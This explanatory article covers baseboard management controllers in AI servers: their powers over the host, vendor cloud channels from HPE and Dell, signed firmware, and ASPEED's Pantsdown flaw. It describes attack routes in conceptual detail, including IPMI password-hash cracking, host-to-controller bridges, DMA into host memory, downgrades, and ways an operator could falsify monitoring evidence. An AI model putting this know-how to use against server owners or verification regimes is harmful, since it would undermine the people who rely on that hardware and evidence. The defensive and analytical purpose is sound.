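# Baseboard management controllers in AI servers and the vendor's access to them

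## What a baseboard management controller is and who controls it

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main circuit board that lets an administrator manage the server remotely, for example to restart it after a crash or install an operating system on a blank disk. It works separately from the server's main processors and has its own processor, memory, network connection and firmware, which is software stored in flash memory that runs when a device powers on. The computer that the BMC manages, meaning the main processors with their memory and operating system, is called the host. Engineers call this kind of remote access out-of-band because the commands go through the BMC and bypass the host's operating system.

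Servers of nearly every brand have a BMC, under trade names such as iLO (HPE) and iDRAC (Dell). According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's DGX H100, a server for training and running AI models, relies on one. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as "trusted components", in the engineering sense that the rest of the machine depends on them and has few means of checking them. So it matters a good deal who can change what a BMC runs. Several companies usually have some control over this, and the server's owner often has less than the companies that made it.

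### The parts on the board

Supermicro, an American server maker, builds the controllers on its recent boards around the AST2600, a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED that has two small ARM processor cores. Each controller has 2 or 4 gigabytes of memory, depending on the generation, and a one-gigabit network connection, and stores its firmware on its own flash chip. Graphcore's *IPU-M2000 BMC specification*, which covers a machine for AI accelerator chips, lists 128 megabytes of boot flash and 1 gigabyte of memory. This is far less than the host has, but it is enough to run a complete Linux system with a web server.

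A server's power supply delivers a weak standby current as long as the machine has mains power. ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, a copy of an old Intel board manual, lists the controller, its memory and its flash among the parts on this 5-volt line. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, the security researcher HD Moore pointed out that the controller is therefore running and reachable over the network before any host firmware has run, and that it keeps running after the host shuts down. Only cutting the mains power stops it. Restarting the host does not, since Intel's specification for IPMI, the older of two standards for commanding a controller, defines a hard reset of the system as one that does not reset the controller.

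The controller connects to the network through either a dedicated port or a shared one. With a dedicated port, it has its own cable and switch port, and the owner can put it on a closed management network. With a shared port, it sends its traffic through the host's network card over a small side link, and the card sorts the two streams by address. Both streams then use one cable and one set of firewall rules, which somebody probably wrote with only the server in mind. Moore notes that the board's designer chooses the layout, but the same chips support both, and a single IPMI command can switch between them. Sending that command requires an administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but a lower privilege level is enough on Huawei machines.

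This is also how controllers end up on the public internet by accident. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes the usual path, in which the configuration resets and the controller picks up an address on whatever network the shared port is plugged into. Unplugging the management cable may therefore not be enough to cut a controller off.

### What it can do to the host

*A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*, published by the security company Rapid7 in 2013, called access to the controller "effectively physical access" to the host. The controller's connections support the comparison well.

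The controller is wired to the power and reset circuits, so it can switch the host on or off or restart it. On most boards it also supplies the server's graphics output. It can send that picture over the network and act as a USB keyboard and mouse, which gives a remote administrator the same console as someone at the machine. Through the same USB connection it can present a disk image stored elsewhere as a drive in the server (virtual media). IPMI includes a setting for what the host boots from next. With these functions, an administrator can restart any host into an operating system of their choosing and then read and write any unencrypted disk. The controller can also replace the host's own firmware, the BIOS or UEFI code that starts the machine before the operating system loads. Supermicro lists all of these as features, including firmware updates that need no software on the host.

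Every controller worth buying has these powers, because customers pay for them. Other powers vary by design. On Dell servers, the controller offers virtual disks to the host's firmware at every boot, and the host's processor runs code from them before the operating system starts. Moore observes that whoever takes over the controller can use this route too. NVIDIA's security researchers, studying a firmware package common in data-centre servers, found an interface that let the controller read and write the flash chip holding the host's firmware. They used it to turn off Secure Boot, the host's check that its operating system loader has a valid signature. Some controllers also have direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write the host's memory without involving its processors. Researchers showed this in 2019 for HPE's iLO4 and Dell's iDRAC.

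Not every controller can read a model's weights directly from the host's memory. A controller's ordinary features are enough to take over the host, but most ways of doing so involve a restart, which an attentive owner can notice. One exception is when an administrator has left a session logged in on the console, where whoever has the controller can start typing. Reading memory directly needs no restart and no program on the host, but whether a given AI server permits it depends on the board, its chips and its settings.

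### Why software on the host cannot see it

A security program on the host can examine the host's memory and disks, but the controller's firmware is stored elsewhere and runs on a separate processor with its own memory. The host can normally only send the controller commands and receive replies written by that firmware. If a program on the host requests the firmware's version number, an implant (malicious firmware that survives reboots and reinstallation) can return the number of the clean version. The iLOBleed implant, which an Iranian security firm found on HPE controllers in 2021, even faked a firmware upgrade. Some older ASPEED chips did let the host read the controller's memory directly, but this was a serious security hole.

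Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disk does not remove an intruder from the controller, because neither changes the controller's flash. The controller's firmware, accounts and settings all survive. NVIDIA writes that intruders can persist through a controller in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect, and the company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own products. NSA (2023), the American signals intelligence agency, warned in joint guidance with CISA that an intruder could also use the controller to disable Secure Boot and the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and records how the host started. The owner would otherwise use these to check whether the host has been compromised.

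A more reliable check has to come from outside the controller. A technician can read the flash chip with separate equipment, or another chip on the board can inspect the firmware before it runs.

### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators usually manage the controller by sending it commands in one of two standard forms. One is IPMI, whose current version, 2.0, dates from 2004. Every IPMI request consists of a function code, a command number and some data, and every response adds a code for success or failure. The format is the same over the network, over a serial line or through the host's mailbox. According to Intel's specification, IPMI's key characteristic is that its functions work independently of the main processors, BIOS and operating system.

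Version 2.0 has a well-known defect in its login procedure. Before the person logging in has proved their identity, the controller sends them HMAC(K, session data). An HMAC is a checksum that depends on a secret key, and here the key K is the account's password. An attacker also knows the session data, so they can save the checksum and compute it for one guessed password after another until one matches, without sending the controller another message. The specification requires this exchange, so no patch can remove it from a controller that follows the standard.

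The industry body DMTF launched Redfish, the newer standard, in 2015 and issued release 2025.4 in January 2026. Redfish works like an ordinary web service. Each part of the server has its own web address, and programs read or change that part with standard web requests. DMTF's *Redfish* (2020) presents the standard as a secure replacement for networked IPMI, whose common commands covered little more than power, temperatures and a text console. Many boards still support both.

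Both standards cover the messages a controller exchanges, not the code that handles them. Two controllers can accept the same Redfish command and run completely different code to carry it out, so conforming to the standard is no evidence about what else that code does.

### From chip designer to operator

A baseboard management controller's hardware and firmware usually come from several companies. For example, the *High-Performance Edge AI Server* from the Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS has a management module with ASPEED's AST2600 chip, which runs MegaRAC firmware from AMI (American Megatrends), a specialist in server firmware.

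ASPEED designs the chip and decides which connections exist in the silicon and whether the chip can check its firmware at startup. ASPEED can change almost nothing about the chip after manufacture. If the silicon contains a bad connection, firmware can at best switch it off.

AMI writes BMC software that many brands share, so a mistake in it can affect many companies' servers, as could a deliberate change. AMI also sells the *MegaRAC Development Kit for the AST2600 BMC*, which gives engineers a test board and access to the firmware so they can adapt it. When NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in firmware of this kind, they reported them to AMI, which coordinated the fixes across its customers.

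The server brand (ASUS in this example) designs the board, decides which of the chip's connections to use, adds its own features, and releases the finished firmware. HPE combines several of these roles, since it develops iLO itself. The operator, who owns or runs the machine, sets the passwords, arranges the network and decides which updates to install. The operator normally cannot write its own firmware and load it onto the controller because of the signature check.

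To sign firmware, a manufacturer computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the finished file and applies a secret signing key to it. The device holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If even one byte of the file changes, the check fails. The server brand normally holds the signing key because it releases the final file, though a very large customer that commissions its own boards may insist on holding it. Supermicro lists signed firmware for every board generation it describes.

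A firmware signature is useful only if the component that checks it can be trusted. If the running firmware checks its own replacement, malicious firmware can skip the check or fake the result. Designers therefore try to start from a root of trust, a component usually fixed in silicon that checks the first piece of firmware before it runs. Each piece then checks the next. Supermicro offers a hardware root of trust for the controller only on boards with the AST2600, so the firmware on its older boards is signed but lacks this protection. An old version with a known vulnerability also still has a valid signature. In 2013 Rapid7 described an attack that loaded an outdated Supermicro release and then broke into it. The features in Supermicro's *Security Center* include a block on such rollbacks.

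The same list includes remote attestation for some products. In attestation, a device produces a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. Typically, the checker sends a fresh random number, and the device returns it with the fingerprints of its firmware, signed with a key that should never leave the device. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The checker then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones, which usually comes from the manufacturer. A report that passes this check therefore shows that the device runs what its manufacturer released. This helps protect against a thief but gives little evidence of whether the manufacturer can be trusted.

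### Outsider, operator and vendor

An outsider needs a way to reach the controller and either a password or a flaw. Both are easier to get than they should be. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a search by the Israeli security company Lava, which found 36,872 management interfaces open to the internet in May 2026. About two thirds gave out the password checksum, and the password could be recovered from more than 30% of those checksums using common word lists or predictable factory formats. Some of the machines belonged to companies that rent out GPUs and had never changed the factory password. Moore's own scan found 24,129 controllers with the checksum problem, close to Lava's 24,650, so the figure is probably about right.

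An outsider can also break into the controller from the host instead of the network. With full control of the host, they can often use the mailbox to create a new administrator account on the controller without a controller password. Rapid7 demonstrated this in 2013, and Moore found the same route in the open-source OpenBMC firmware in 2026. To install malicious firmware, the outsider must also get past the signature check, which requires a flaw in the check or a stolen key.

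The operator has the controller's passwords and physical access to the server, so it can use all of the controller's ordinary functions by design. Running altered controller firmware is harder. It requires a flaw, the vendor's cooperation, or physical work on the flash chip, though a hardware root of trust should block the physical method. Most security writing reasonably ignores the operator as a threat, since few owners want to tamper with their own servers. But the operator can become a threat when someone else relies on information from those servers.

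The vendor, the manufacturer that holds the signing key, does not need to exploit a flaw to change the controller's firmware. It can write and sign new firmware, and any check that works correctly will accept it. It does need a vendor channel, meaning any route by which it can change or read the controller after sale, such as updates, cloud management or support access. That route often passes through the operator, who has to install the update but can seldom judge what is in it. A criminal who steals the key, or a government that can compel the company, can also sign firmware.

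Better security reduces only some of this risk. Strong passwords and closed networks keep outsiders away. A stricter signature check blocks both outsiders and operators who want to load their own firmware, so only the holder of the key can change the controller. The vendor intends this, but an operator with no reason to trust the vendor will see it differently.

If states agreed to check each other's AI training, a verifying state would check a cluster in a monitored state. Much of its evidence (logs, power readings, reports of which software the machines loaded) would come from servers that contain these controllers. The operator would be the monitored state or a company under its authority, and would have the passwords and physical possession of the hardware. The vendor might be subject to the laws of the verifying state or a third country. The verifying state would have to ask whether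 the operator had used the controllers to falsify the evidence, while the monitored state would have to ask whether a signed update could let a foreign government read data from its machines or switch them off.

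## How server makers reach the controller after sale

Server makers describe much of their access to sold machines openly, because customers pay for it as a service. HPE sells one such service, Compute Ops Management, a website in HPE's cloud where a company's administrators can manage all their HPE servers, wherever the machines are. Each server connects through its iLO controller. HPE (2025) has published a security guide to the service that is detailed enough to follow one connection from beginning to end.

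### How iLO connects to HPE's cloud

The owner registers the server with the service and turns on cloud management in iLO. iLO then opens an encrypted connection to HPE on port 443, the port that secure websites use. HPE's cloud never opens a connection to the server. This suits company firewalls, which usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. The owner only has to permit outgoing traffic to a short list of HPE addresses.

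iLO and the cloud service then prove their identities to each other. Every HPE server leaves the factory with a certificate, a signed statement of the machine's identity that nobody can alter afterwards. In HPE's 2022 post *Next-gen secure server management*, the service's chief technologist explains that iLO presents this certificate and the cloud checks HPE's signature and the serial number. iLO in turn checks that the cloud's certificate comes from HPE. These checks keep out impostors on both sides, but HPE rather than the owner issues both sides' credentials.

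After the checks, the connection becomes a WebSocket, a web connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. HPE's cloud can then request information or send a command at any time, regardless of which side opened the connection. If the network fails, iLO retries at growing intervals, eventually once a day, until it reconnects.

Companies often inspect encrypted traffic with a proxy that decrypts the data, examines it and encrypts it again. This fails for a server's connections to HPE because the proxy cannot present a certificate from HPE, and HPE tells customers to set up their inspection so that it does not interrupt these connections. The owner can see when a server exchanges data with HPE, and how much, but must rely on HPE's account of what the data contains.

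### What leaves the server and what can come back

HPE's cloud stores each server's inventory and health status. An HPE product specification also mentions one-hour power consumption figures and support cases that automatically include a health log. Under an older support scheme for iLO 5, once the owner had registered a server, HPE received its health log every seven days and its configuration every 30 days. According to HPE's *Active Health System data collection*, a customer who sends in such a log agrees that HPE may use it for analysis and quality improvement as well as repairs.

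In the HPE forum thread *Privacy Mode to hide IPs and hostnames?* (2024), an HPE employee said that most of the service's screens show a server's host name and serial number, and that the company would still have to design a way to hide them.

None of this data includes files from the host, and HPE says the host's operating system and applications exchange no data with the service. Even so, HPE could learn the number and type of servers in an AI cluster from the inventory, and roughly when they were busy from the power figures.

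The service can also control servers through ordinary controller functions, such as switching them on and off and updating their firmware. HPE lists two others, operating system installation and a single login that takes an administrator from the cloud website straight into iLO.

Normally the customer's administrators send these cloud commands. An administrator logs in to HPE's website, which checks whether their role allows the command. The roles the owner sets up in iLO apply only to people who log in to iLO directly, so for cloud commands iLO appears to rely on HPE's cloud to have checked the person. If so, anyone who controlled the right part of that cloud could send a command that iLO could not distinguish from the customer's.

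HPE has rules against misuse of this position. Its development teams and partners have no access to customer data, and a few engineers can read user names, addresses and details of the server network only with the customer's permission. An outside auditor has also examined HPE's security controls for a SOC 2 attestation. These rules should restrain a curious employee, but they offer less protection against a court order or an intruder in HPE's systems, because the access is still technically possible. Customers can choose to keep their data in the Americas, Europe or Asia-Pacific, but HPE is an American company and is subject to US law wherever it stores the data.

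An outsider could also try to steal a customer's cloud login, which might give access to a whole fleet of servers at once. HPE recommends a second login factor but still accepts a password alone.

The owner can end the connection by turning off cloud management in iLO or resetting iLO to its factory settings. HPE says the connection then stays off until someone restores it. Blocking HPE's addresses at the firewall also works, but iLO will keep trying to connect, so daily attempts in the firewall log are a sign that the feature is still on.

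### Dell's version

Dell's equivalent is the Dell Connectivity Client, a small program that runs on iDRAC, Dell's controller. It differs from HPE's service mainly in its default setting. An HPE owner has to turn the connection on, even though orders for one generation of HPE servers included a three-year subscription by default, according to ITPro's *HPE GreenLake Compute Ops Management review*. Dell ships most new servers with its client on unless the buyer opts out when ordering, and the client tries to reach Dell once iDRAC starts. Dell began installing the client at the factory in December 2024, according to its support article *PowerEdge*, updated in March 2026.

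Dell asks for consent on the order page, where *Help Me Choose* explains that selecting "Enable" means agreeing to the connection and to sending data. But the person who fills in the order may never speak to the person responsible for the network.

The client sends Dell configuration data, alerts, performance measurements, logs and technical support reports. Dell calls the connection "bi-directional", but the client cannot update many servers at once. Dell directs customers to OpenManage Enterprise, a separate management console, for bulk updates. As documented, the client gives Dell less control than HPE's service gives HPE.

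However, the client updates itself. Dell installs a lightweight version at the factory, which replaces itself with a fuller one after it first connects. The client also tries to install any newer version Dell makes available. Dell can therefore change a program on the controller without the owner approving each change. How much power this gives Dell depends on how strictly iDRAC confines the program.

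Dell also offers remote support, in which its technicians log in to a customer's equipment to diagnose and fix a fault. It is standard on most Dell storage products, and customers can enable it for servers. The session runs through a gateway, which is Dell software that the customer installs on its own network. According to Dell's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), technicians must use a two-factor login, and the gateway keeps a record of every session that the customer can read. With an additional policy server, the customer can block all sessions. For many products, Dell staff can also carry out entire upgrades remotely.

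Dell's customers can refuse a session on a machine in their own building, whereas HPE's engineers need permission only under HPE's internal rules. Dell also wrote the gateway software, so its customers still rely on Dell to some extent.

### The signed update file

A server with no route to the internet can still receive its vendor's firmware. The operator downloads the update on another computer, carries it across and installs it by hand. HPE (2021) gives the steps for iLO 5 in a security bulletin: unpack the download, open iLO's web page, select the local file and press the "Flash" button. iLO then checks HPE's signature.

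HPE made these files harder to inspect in early 2020, when it began encrypting iLO 5 updates, starting with version 2. Security researchers Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021) report in *HPE iLO 5 security* that their existing tools could no longer unpack the firmware, and that they needed about two months to regain that ability. Inside they found four new programs that seemed to add little that attackers could use. HPE had apparently hidden nothing sinister, but an ordinary customer had no practical way of knowing that.

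The researchers did not see "a huge gain in terms of security" from the encryption, because a determined attacker could repeat their work and the signature check was already supposed to stop tampering. Encryption probably slows down attackers who compare old and new versions to find the flaw HPE has just fixed, but it also slows down anyone who wants to check HPE's work.

Without encryption, the operator would still receive only machine code, not source code. Specialists can work out what machine code does, but this takes a long time, and they have to re-examine it with every release.

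The operator can still run some simpler checks, such as installing the update on a spare server and watching its network traffic. It can also compare the file's hash with that of a copy another customer downloaded, which would expose a version made for one target. This check is an advantage of updating by hand. A server that fetches its own firmware from HPE's cloud first identifies itself by serial number, so HPE could in principle send that machine a different file.

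Neither check would catch harmful code that HPE had put into the release for all customers and that stayed inactive until a certain date or until it found a certain serial number. People have alleged that states put malicious code into server updates, and this route could carry such code whether or not those allegations are true.

An operator who distrusts a new release may want to go back to an old one. HPE's 2021 bulletin warns that a downgrade brings back the flaws that the update fixed, which implies that some servers allow downgrades. Gazet and colleagues tried to install version 1.20, which had a known vulnerability, on two HPE models. The older model accepted it, but they could install nothing older than 1.40 on the newer one. They also concluded that the hardware could not permanently revoke an old version that HPE had signed.

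A downgrade lets a careful operator return to firmware that outside experts have already studied. It also gives an operator who wants to tamper with the controller the same way in that Rapid7 described on Supermicro boards. A verifying state would therefore want to know which firmware version each controller is running and to have hardware that blocks downgrades, though the monitored state might prefer to keep the option.

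### Whether this is a backdoor

A backdoor is usually a way into a system that the owner does not know about or cannot close. Compute Ops Management does not fit this definition, because HPE publishes the addresses it uses and the owner must turn it on and can turn it off. Dell's client is harder to classify because it is on by default, but Dell documents it and lets the buyer refuse it.

A hidden channel could use many of the same features, since the controller already has a network connection, a factory identity and firmware that only its maker can sign. A vendor, or a government that could compel it, would need to add little to create such a channel, though this is not evidence that one exists.

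The setting that turns off cloud management is part of the vendor's firmware, so it cannot prove on its own that the connection has ended. The owner needs evidence from equipment the vendor did not supply, such as another company's firewall. If the controller still tries to reach the internet with cloud management off, the owner has good reason to investigate.

Vendors defend their access mainly by saying that it keeps servers running and secure. Dell says that its data lets it predict some failures and send replacement parts before they happen. HPE can point to how quickly it fixed the new iLO 5 flaws that Gazet and colleagues reported in February 2021. It released a fix on 26 March and told customers to install it immediately. A company that updates thousands of servers by hand might need months, whereas a cloud service can schedule the work for all of them.

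This argument is convincing for most companies, which have much more to fear from criminals who find their controllers on the internet than from HPE. It is weaker for an owner who worries mainly about the vendor or the vendor's government. HPE also scans servers for invalid firmware and quarantines what it finds, but this does not help such an owner, because firmware counts as valid if HPE has signed it.

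### What an isolated AI cluster would still use

An isolated AI cluster would lose the cloud service, the automatic reports and remote support. This would change little for some owners, because in March 2025 regulations still prevented Dell's client from connecting from China or from countries under embargo.

The isolation has to include any gateway, because a single gateway with access to both the cluster and the internet could restore the vendor's connection to every server behind it. HPE's *Server management* offers a gateway that combines the connections of many iLO controllers, and Dell has a similar one.

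Vendor code would still arrive in signed update files and on replacement parts, since a new motherboard comes with the vendor's firmware already on its controller. On a properly isolated network, this code could act, for example by switching servers off on a chosen date, but it could not report back or receive new instructions before the next delivery. A monitored state would therefore have more reason to fear sabotage than spying through these deliveries.

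Some information may still reach the vendor with the operator's help. When a server fails, the operator can download its health log and send it to the vendor. HPE offers to convert these logs into a readable table, which suggests the raw file is hard for a customer to read. Malicious firmware could in principle hide data in the log. The file is probably far too small for a large model's weights, but an encryption key would fit easily.

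An operator who refuses all updates leaves known flaws open to anyone who gets into the cluster by another route. Gazet and colleagues advise owners to patch their controllers, isolate them and monitor them. Patching conflicts with isolation, because every patch brings in new code from the vendor. A cautious operator might install only the fixes for serious flaws, and wait a few weeks after each release so that other customers and researchers have time to find problems.

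## ASPEED's controller chips and the Pantsdown flaw

A server brand that writes and signs its own firmware still depends on the designer of the chip that runs it, which for most brands is ASPEED. In January 2019, engineers showed that two generations of ASPEED chips let the host read and change the controller's memory unless the firmware prevented it, which several brands' firmware failed to do.

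### ASPEED and its chips

ASPEED was founded in 2004 and is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. ASPEED Technology (2026) calls itself "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. It bought a competitor, Broadcom's Emulex Pilot controller business, in 2016.

The 2019 flaw affects the AST2400 and AST2500. The AST2600 followed them, and the AST2700, which ASPEED counts as its eighth generation, is the newest chip. According to a June announcement by ASPEED Technology (2026), the AST2700 has a root of trust based on Caliptra 2.x, a design for checking firmware in hardware.

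Customers usually test a new controller for two or three years before they buy it in quantity. ASPEED's chairman, Chris Lin, said in July 2026 that the AST2700 had reached volume sales sooner. He expected shipments of up to several million that year and possibly several times as many in 2027. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which reported his remarks in *AI 需求旺到2028年 信驊下半年營運加速 AST2700放量添柴火*, put ASPEED's share of the world market at close to 80% without giving a source.

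Other estimates are a little lower. Taipei Times (November 2024) gave 70%. The investment bank Morgan Stanley also estimated about 70%, but only for servers built around ordinary processors, according to 聯合新聞網's *信驊BMC晶片 出貨看增*, from about May 2026. It named Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba among the companies that end up using the chips. ASPEED's share may have grown since 2024, or the sources may be counting different things.

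AI has increased both the number of servers and the number of controllers in each rack. ASPEED told the Taipei Times (2025) that a system built on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, typically has 71 controllers, compared with 15 in racks using the older H100. ASPEED has also raised its forecast for the whole market in 2030 from 46.5 million to 65.77 million controllers. It expects AI to increase demand mainly for general-purpose servers, which can run many AI applications without a GPU.

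### Who makes the chips, and how scarce they are

Several companies share the work of manufacturing ASPEED's chips. ASE, a Taiwanese company, packages them by enclosing the bare silicon and adding its electrical connections. 三立新聞網 reported in *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026) that ASPEED had reserved capacity at ASE from 2027 to the end of 2028. Sigurd tests the finished chips, partly on a line that simulates a server under heavy load.

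ASPEED named both partners in a December 2026 statement, which appears in 聯合新聞網's *信驊科技攜手供應鏈夥伴 以前瞻備料與產能協議打造穩定供應鏈韌性*. In it, ASPEED did not name the foundry that makes the silicon. The company said its supply chain centres on local partners, so much of the work probably takes place in Taiwan.

The chips became scarce in 2026. In April the market research firm TrendForce found that buyers were waiting 21 to 26 weeks for a controller, up from 11 to 16, according to Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026). Foundries had limited capacity for the older manufacturing processes that controllers use, and they gave priority to urgent, more profitable AI orders. Buyers waited even longer, nearly a year, for some processors and circuit boards. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments that year from almost 20% to about 13% because of such shortages.

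By September, ASPEED's orders for 2027 already exceeded the revenue it expected for all of 2026 (Han, 2026, *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease*). Lin said that supply was improving and would improve further in early 2027. For 2028, he worried less about demand than about how much manufacturing capacity ASPEED could get. 聯合新聞網's *信驊2027訂單爆棚 林鴻明：下半年逐季成長、明年量價齊揚* reported the same remarks, along with an analyst estimate that ASPEED's average price was still under 20 US dollars. That is a tiny part of an AI server's price, but the maker cannot finish the server without the chip.

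### How Pantsdown worked

Pantsdown is the nickname of a flaw listed as CVE-2019-6260 in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) explained it one connection at a time in *CVE-2019-6260*.

Inside a chip like the AST2500, the memory, the flash and the settings that control the hardware all have numbered addresses. The controller's processor reaches them over internal wires called a bus. ASPEED also built in bridges, circuits that join this bus to the links between the controller and the host. A program on the host can use a bridge to read or change the contents of any given address, much as the controller's own processor can, and it needs no controller password to do so.

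Three of these routes from the host are open when the chip first receives power. They run through LPC (a slow link for simple devices), the controller's graphics device, and its direct memory access engine. A serial debugging port is also open. Using it requires a password fixed in the hardware and normally a physical connection, but some data centres attach such ports to a network. Two more bridges start closed, and Jeffery and colleagues rated their risk as low.

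ASPEED documented the bridges in its programming guide as features that help developers recover a controller during development, or let the host operate the controller's hardware on a board that has no controller firmware. These uses are sensible on a test bench, but server makers sold finished machines with the bridges still open.

Someone with full control of the host could therefore copy the controller's firmware, alter it and write it back. They could also change the controller's passwords in its memory while it was running, or disable the controller until somebody cut the mains power. Writing directly to the flash bypassed the signature check on ordinary updates. A separate check at startup could catch the altered firmware, but Jeffery and colleagues warned that these controllers might not have one, so the owner would probably find the change hard to detect.

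An outsider on the internet could not normally use Pantsdown without first breaking into the host. A customer who rents a whole physical server already has full control of the host, and could leave an implant in the controller for the next customer. Jeffery and colleagues pointed to this kind of rental, which is also a common way to rent GPUs.

The operator always has full control of the host too, so under a monitoring agreement it could use open bridges to load its own controller firmware without the vendor's key and without opening the machine. A verifying state would have good reason to want the bridges closed, even if no outsider could reach the cluster.

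### Why one design affected many brands

Jeffery and colleagues found the problem in OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's firmware, on servers with Intel-compatible processors and IBM's POWER processors. Different developers wrote the three kinds of firmware, but all of them ran on chips that start with the same bridges open. MITRE's official entry for the flaw, *CVE-2019-6260*, also links to security notices from the storage company NetApp and from Broadcom, whose notice covers its Brocade network equipment.

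Chip designers usually give customers starter code to adapt for their own boards, so ASPEED's defaults could end up in customers' servers without ASPEED ever accessing those servers. Its starter code for the AST2500 limited the memory access engine to a small area reserved for graphics, but its code for the older AST2400 did not. Jeffery and colleagues therefore rated this route a high risk on the AST2400 and a low risk on the AST2500.

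In chips already sold, only firmware could close the bridges, and doing so was awkward. The setting that closes the LPC bridge blocks only writes, so the host can still read the controller's memory. Blocking reads as well means turning off a wider function, which the host may need for its serial ports or its mailbox to the controller. Some kinds of controller restart also reopen the bridges until the firmware closes them again, and a program on the host can usually request a restart.

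Some boards use a bridge for legitimate purposes, so no single fix could suit every server. OpenBMC's developers wrote a patch that each board's maintainers had to turn on. Some servers also needed changes to the host's firmware. Reynolds (2019) announced OpenBMC's security notice at the end of January in *CVE 2019-6260: Unsecured ASPEED AHB Bridges*. Supermicro said in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* that it was still working with ASPEED on fixes and would announce the affected products later.

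Moore says affected parts kept shipping "for years after" the disclosure, but gives no end date or list of models. Servers sold in those years were not necessarily vulnerable, because an AST2500 is protected against the host if its firmware closes the bridges properly. A buyer therefore cannot judge a server by the chip's model number alone and has to test the exact board and firmware version. IBM wrote a program to do this and planned to publish it.

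It is less clear whether the AST2600 has the same weakness. Moore's DEF CON slides list it among the chips that ship with their bridges enabled, but Moore names only the AST2400 and AST2500 in another version of the talk. Jeffery and colleagues examined only the two older chips. Moore also warns in the DEF CON slides that software can later clear the settings that protect the bridges. Owners of AST2600 boards would be wise to test them and to retest after a firmware update.

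### From the controller to the host

Pantsdown gives the host access to the controller. The controller's access to the host matters more for keeping an AI model secret, because the controller can read the host's memory without a restart.

An ASPEED chip's PCIe connection could make this possible. The chip supplies the server's graphics over PCIe, the fast link that GPUs and network cards also use. Devices on PCIe can read and write the host's memory by DMA once they have permission to start transfers themselves, which the host normally grants. As part of a wider project at the security company runZero, Moore studied how much of this access ASPEED chips can gain. He marked the ASPEED work as unfinished in August 2026, so the limits he found may not hold.

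On the AST2400 and AST2500, the controller can give itself the permission. However, these chips use 32-bit addresses for the transfers, so they can reach only 4 gibibytes, or 1/512 of the memory in a host with 2 tebibytes. Moore found few useful targets in this range. Someone who controlled the host's startup settings could force it to use only the lowest 4 gibibytes, but the owner of an AI server would probably notice that almost all of its memory was missing.

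The AST2600 can use 64-bit addresses, which cover all the memory any server has, but it is much harder for this chip to get permission to start transfers. Moore found another route that needs no such permission. It uses eSPI, the successor to the LPC link, and lets the controller write to the host's memory but not read it.

Write access alone could still be dangerous, because an attacker who changed the right part of a running program could make the host read the data and send it out. But they would have to know where that part was without being able to read the memory, and a wrong guess might crash the server. In an AI server, the model's weights are also in the GPUs' own memory much of the time, so access to the host's memory does not automatically include access to them.

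These limits apply to the vendor as well as to outsiders. A valid signature lets new firmware run on the controller, but that firmware cannot lengthen the chip's addresses or add a connection the board lacks. A state that fears a malicious update should therefore examine the hardware as well as who holds the signing key.

### What an IOMMU prevents

An IOMMU is the part of the host that controls devices' access to memory. The host's operating system gives it a table of the memory each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for anything else. With a strict table, a controller could use only the memory the host had set aside for it, so it could not search the rest for keys or model weights.

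Moore found that the IOMMU still restricts the AST2400 and AST2500, even when the controller has given itself permission to start transfers. His slides don't show whether the IOMMU also stops the AST2600's writes over eSPI, so turning it on may not block every route.

The protection also depends on the host's firmware, which helps set up the IOMMU at startup and which the controller can often replace. Moore lists altering this firmware as one way to start the machine with the IOMMU off. Another is to interfere with the host's memory during startup, before the protection is fully in place, although he found the timing difficult on a recent generation of AMD-based Supermicro boards.

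Both methods work while the host is starting, so an attacker loses some of the secrecy that makes direct memory access attractive. An owner who records every restart and then checks that the IOMMU is on has a reasonable chance of noticing the attack. The owner also needs to check the host's firmware, because the reported settings might be false if the firmware has been altered.

An IOMMU has no effect on the controller's ordinary powers, such as starting the host from a different disk.

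### What depends on ASPEED

Another flaw like Pantsdown could affect servers from most brands at once. An attack developed on one brand's board might need only small changes to work on another's. Attackers would still need access to the vulnerable connection, which some firmware might already have closed. A mistake in a brand's own login page is unrelated to ASPEED and would affect other brands only if they shared the code.

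If ASPEED stopped supplying chips, existing servers would keep running, because a controller already on a board needs nothing more from ASPEED and gets its updates from the server brand. Brands could build new servers until their stocks of chips ran out. Switching to another chip would then mean redesigning the board and adapting the firmware. This could be slow, since customers usually spend two or three years on testing. A competitor would also struggle to find the factory capacity to supply 70% or 80% of the market.

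A war or blockade around Taiwan would also interrupt the supply of advanced AI processors, so the controller would be only one of many missing parts. ASPEED matters more as a separate risk if a disruption affects only that company, such as an export ban or an accident at a partner's factory. A government could delay new AI clusters by withholding this part, which costs less than 20 dollars, but doing so would not switch off existing clusters.

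A deliberately compromised chip design would be harder to deal with. A circuit hidden in the silicon would remain whether the controller ran AMI's firmware, OpenBMC or a brand's own. The circuit might also escape attestation, which covers firmware but not wiring.

Such a circuit would have limits, because ASPEED designs one chip for many customers and does not control their boards, networks or later firmware. To steal data, the circuit would have to find it, get it past any IOMMU and send it over a network that the owner might be monitoring. Sabotage would be simpler, since the controller is already connected to the power and reset circuits. Nothing in the Pantsdown case suggests that ASPEED meant any harm, but the case shows that server makers can overlook a powerful connection for a long time even when it is in the manual.

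ASPEED does not normally hold the signing key, so it also lacks the access that HPE and Dell have after a sale. It can still influence later updates through the starter code that brands choose to adopt.

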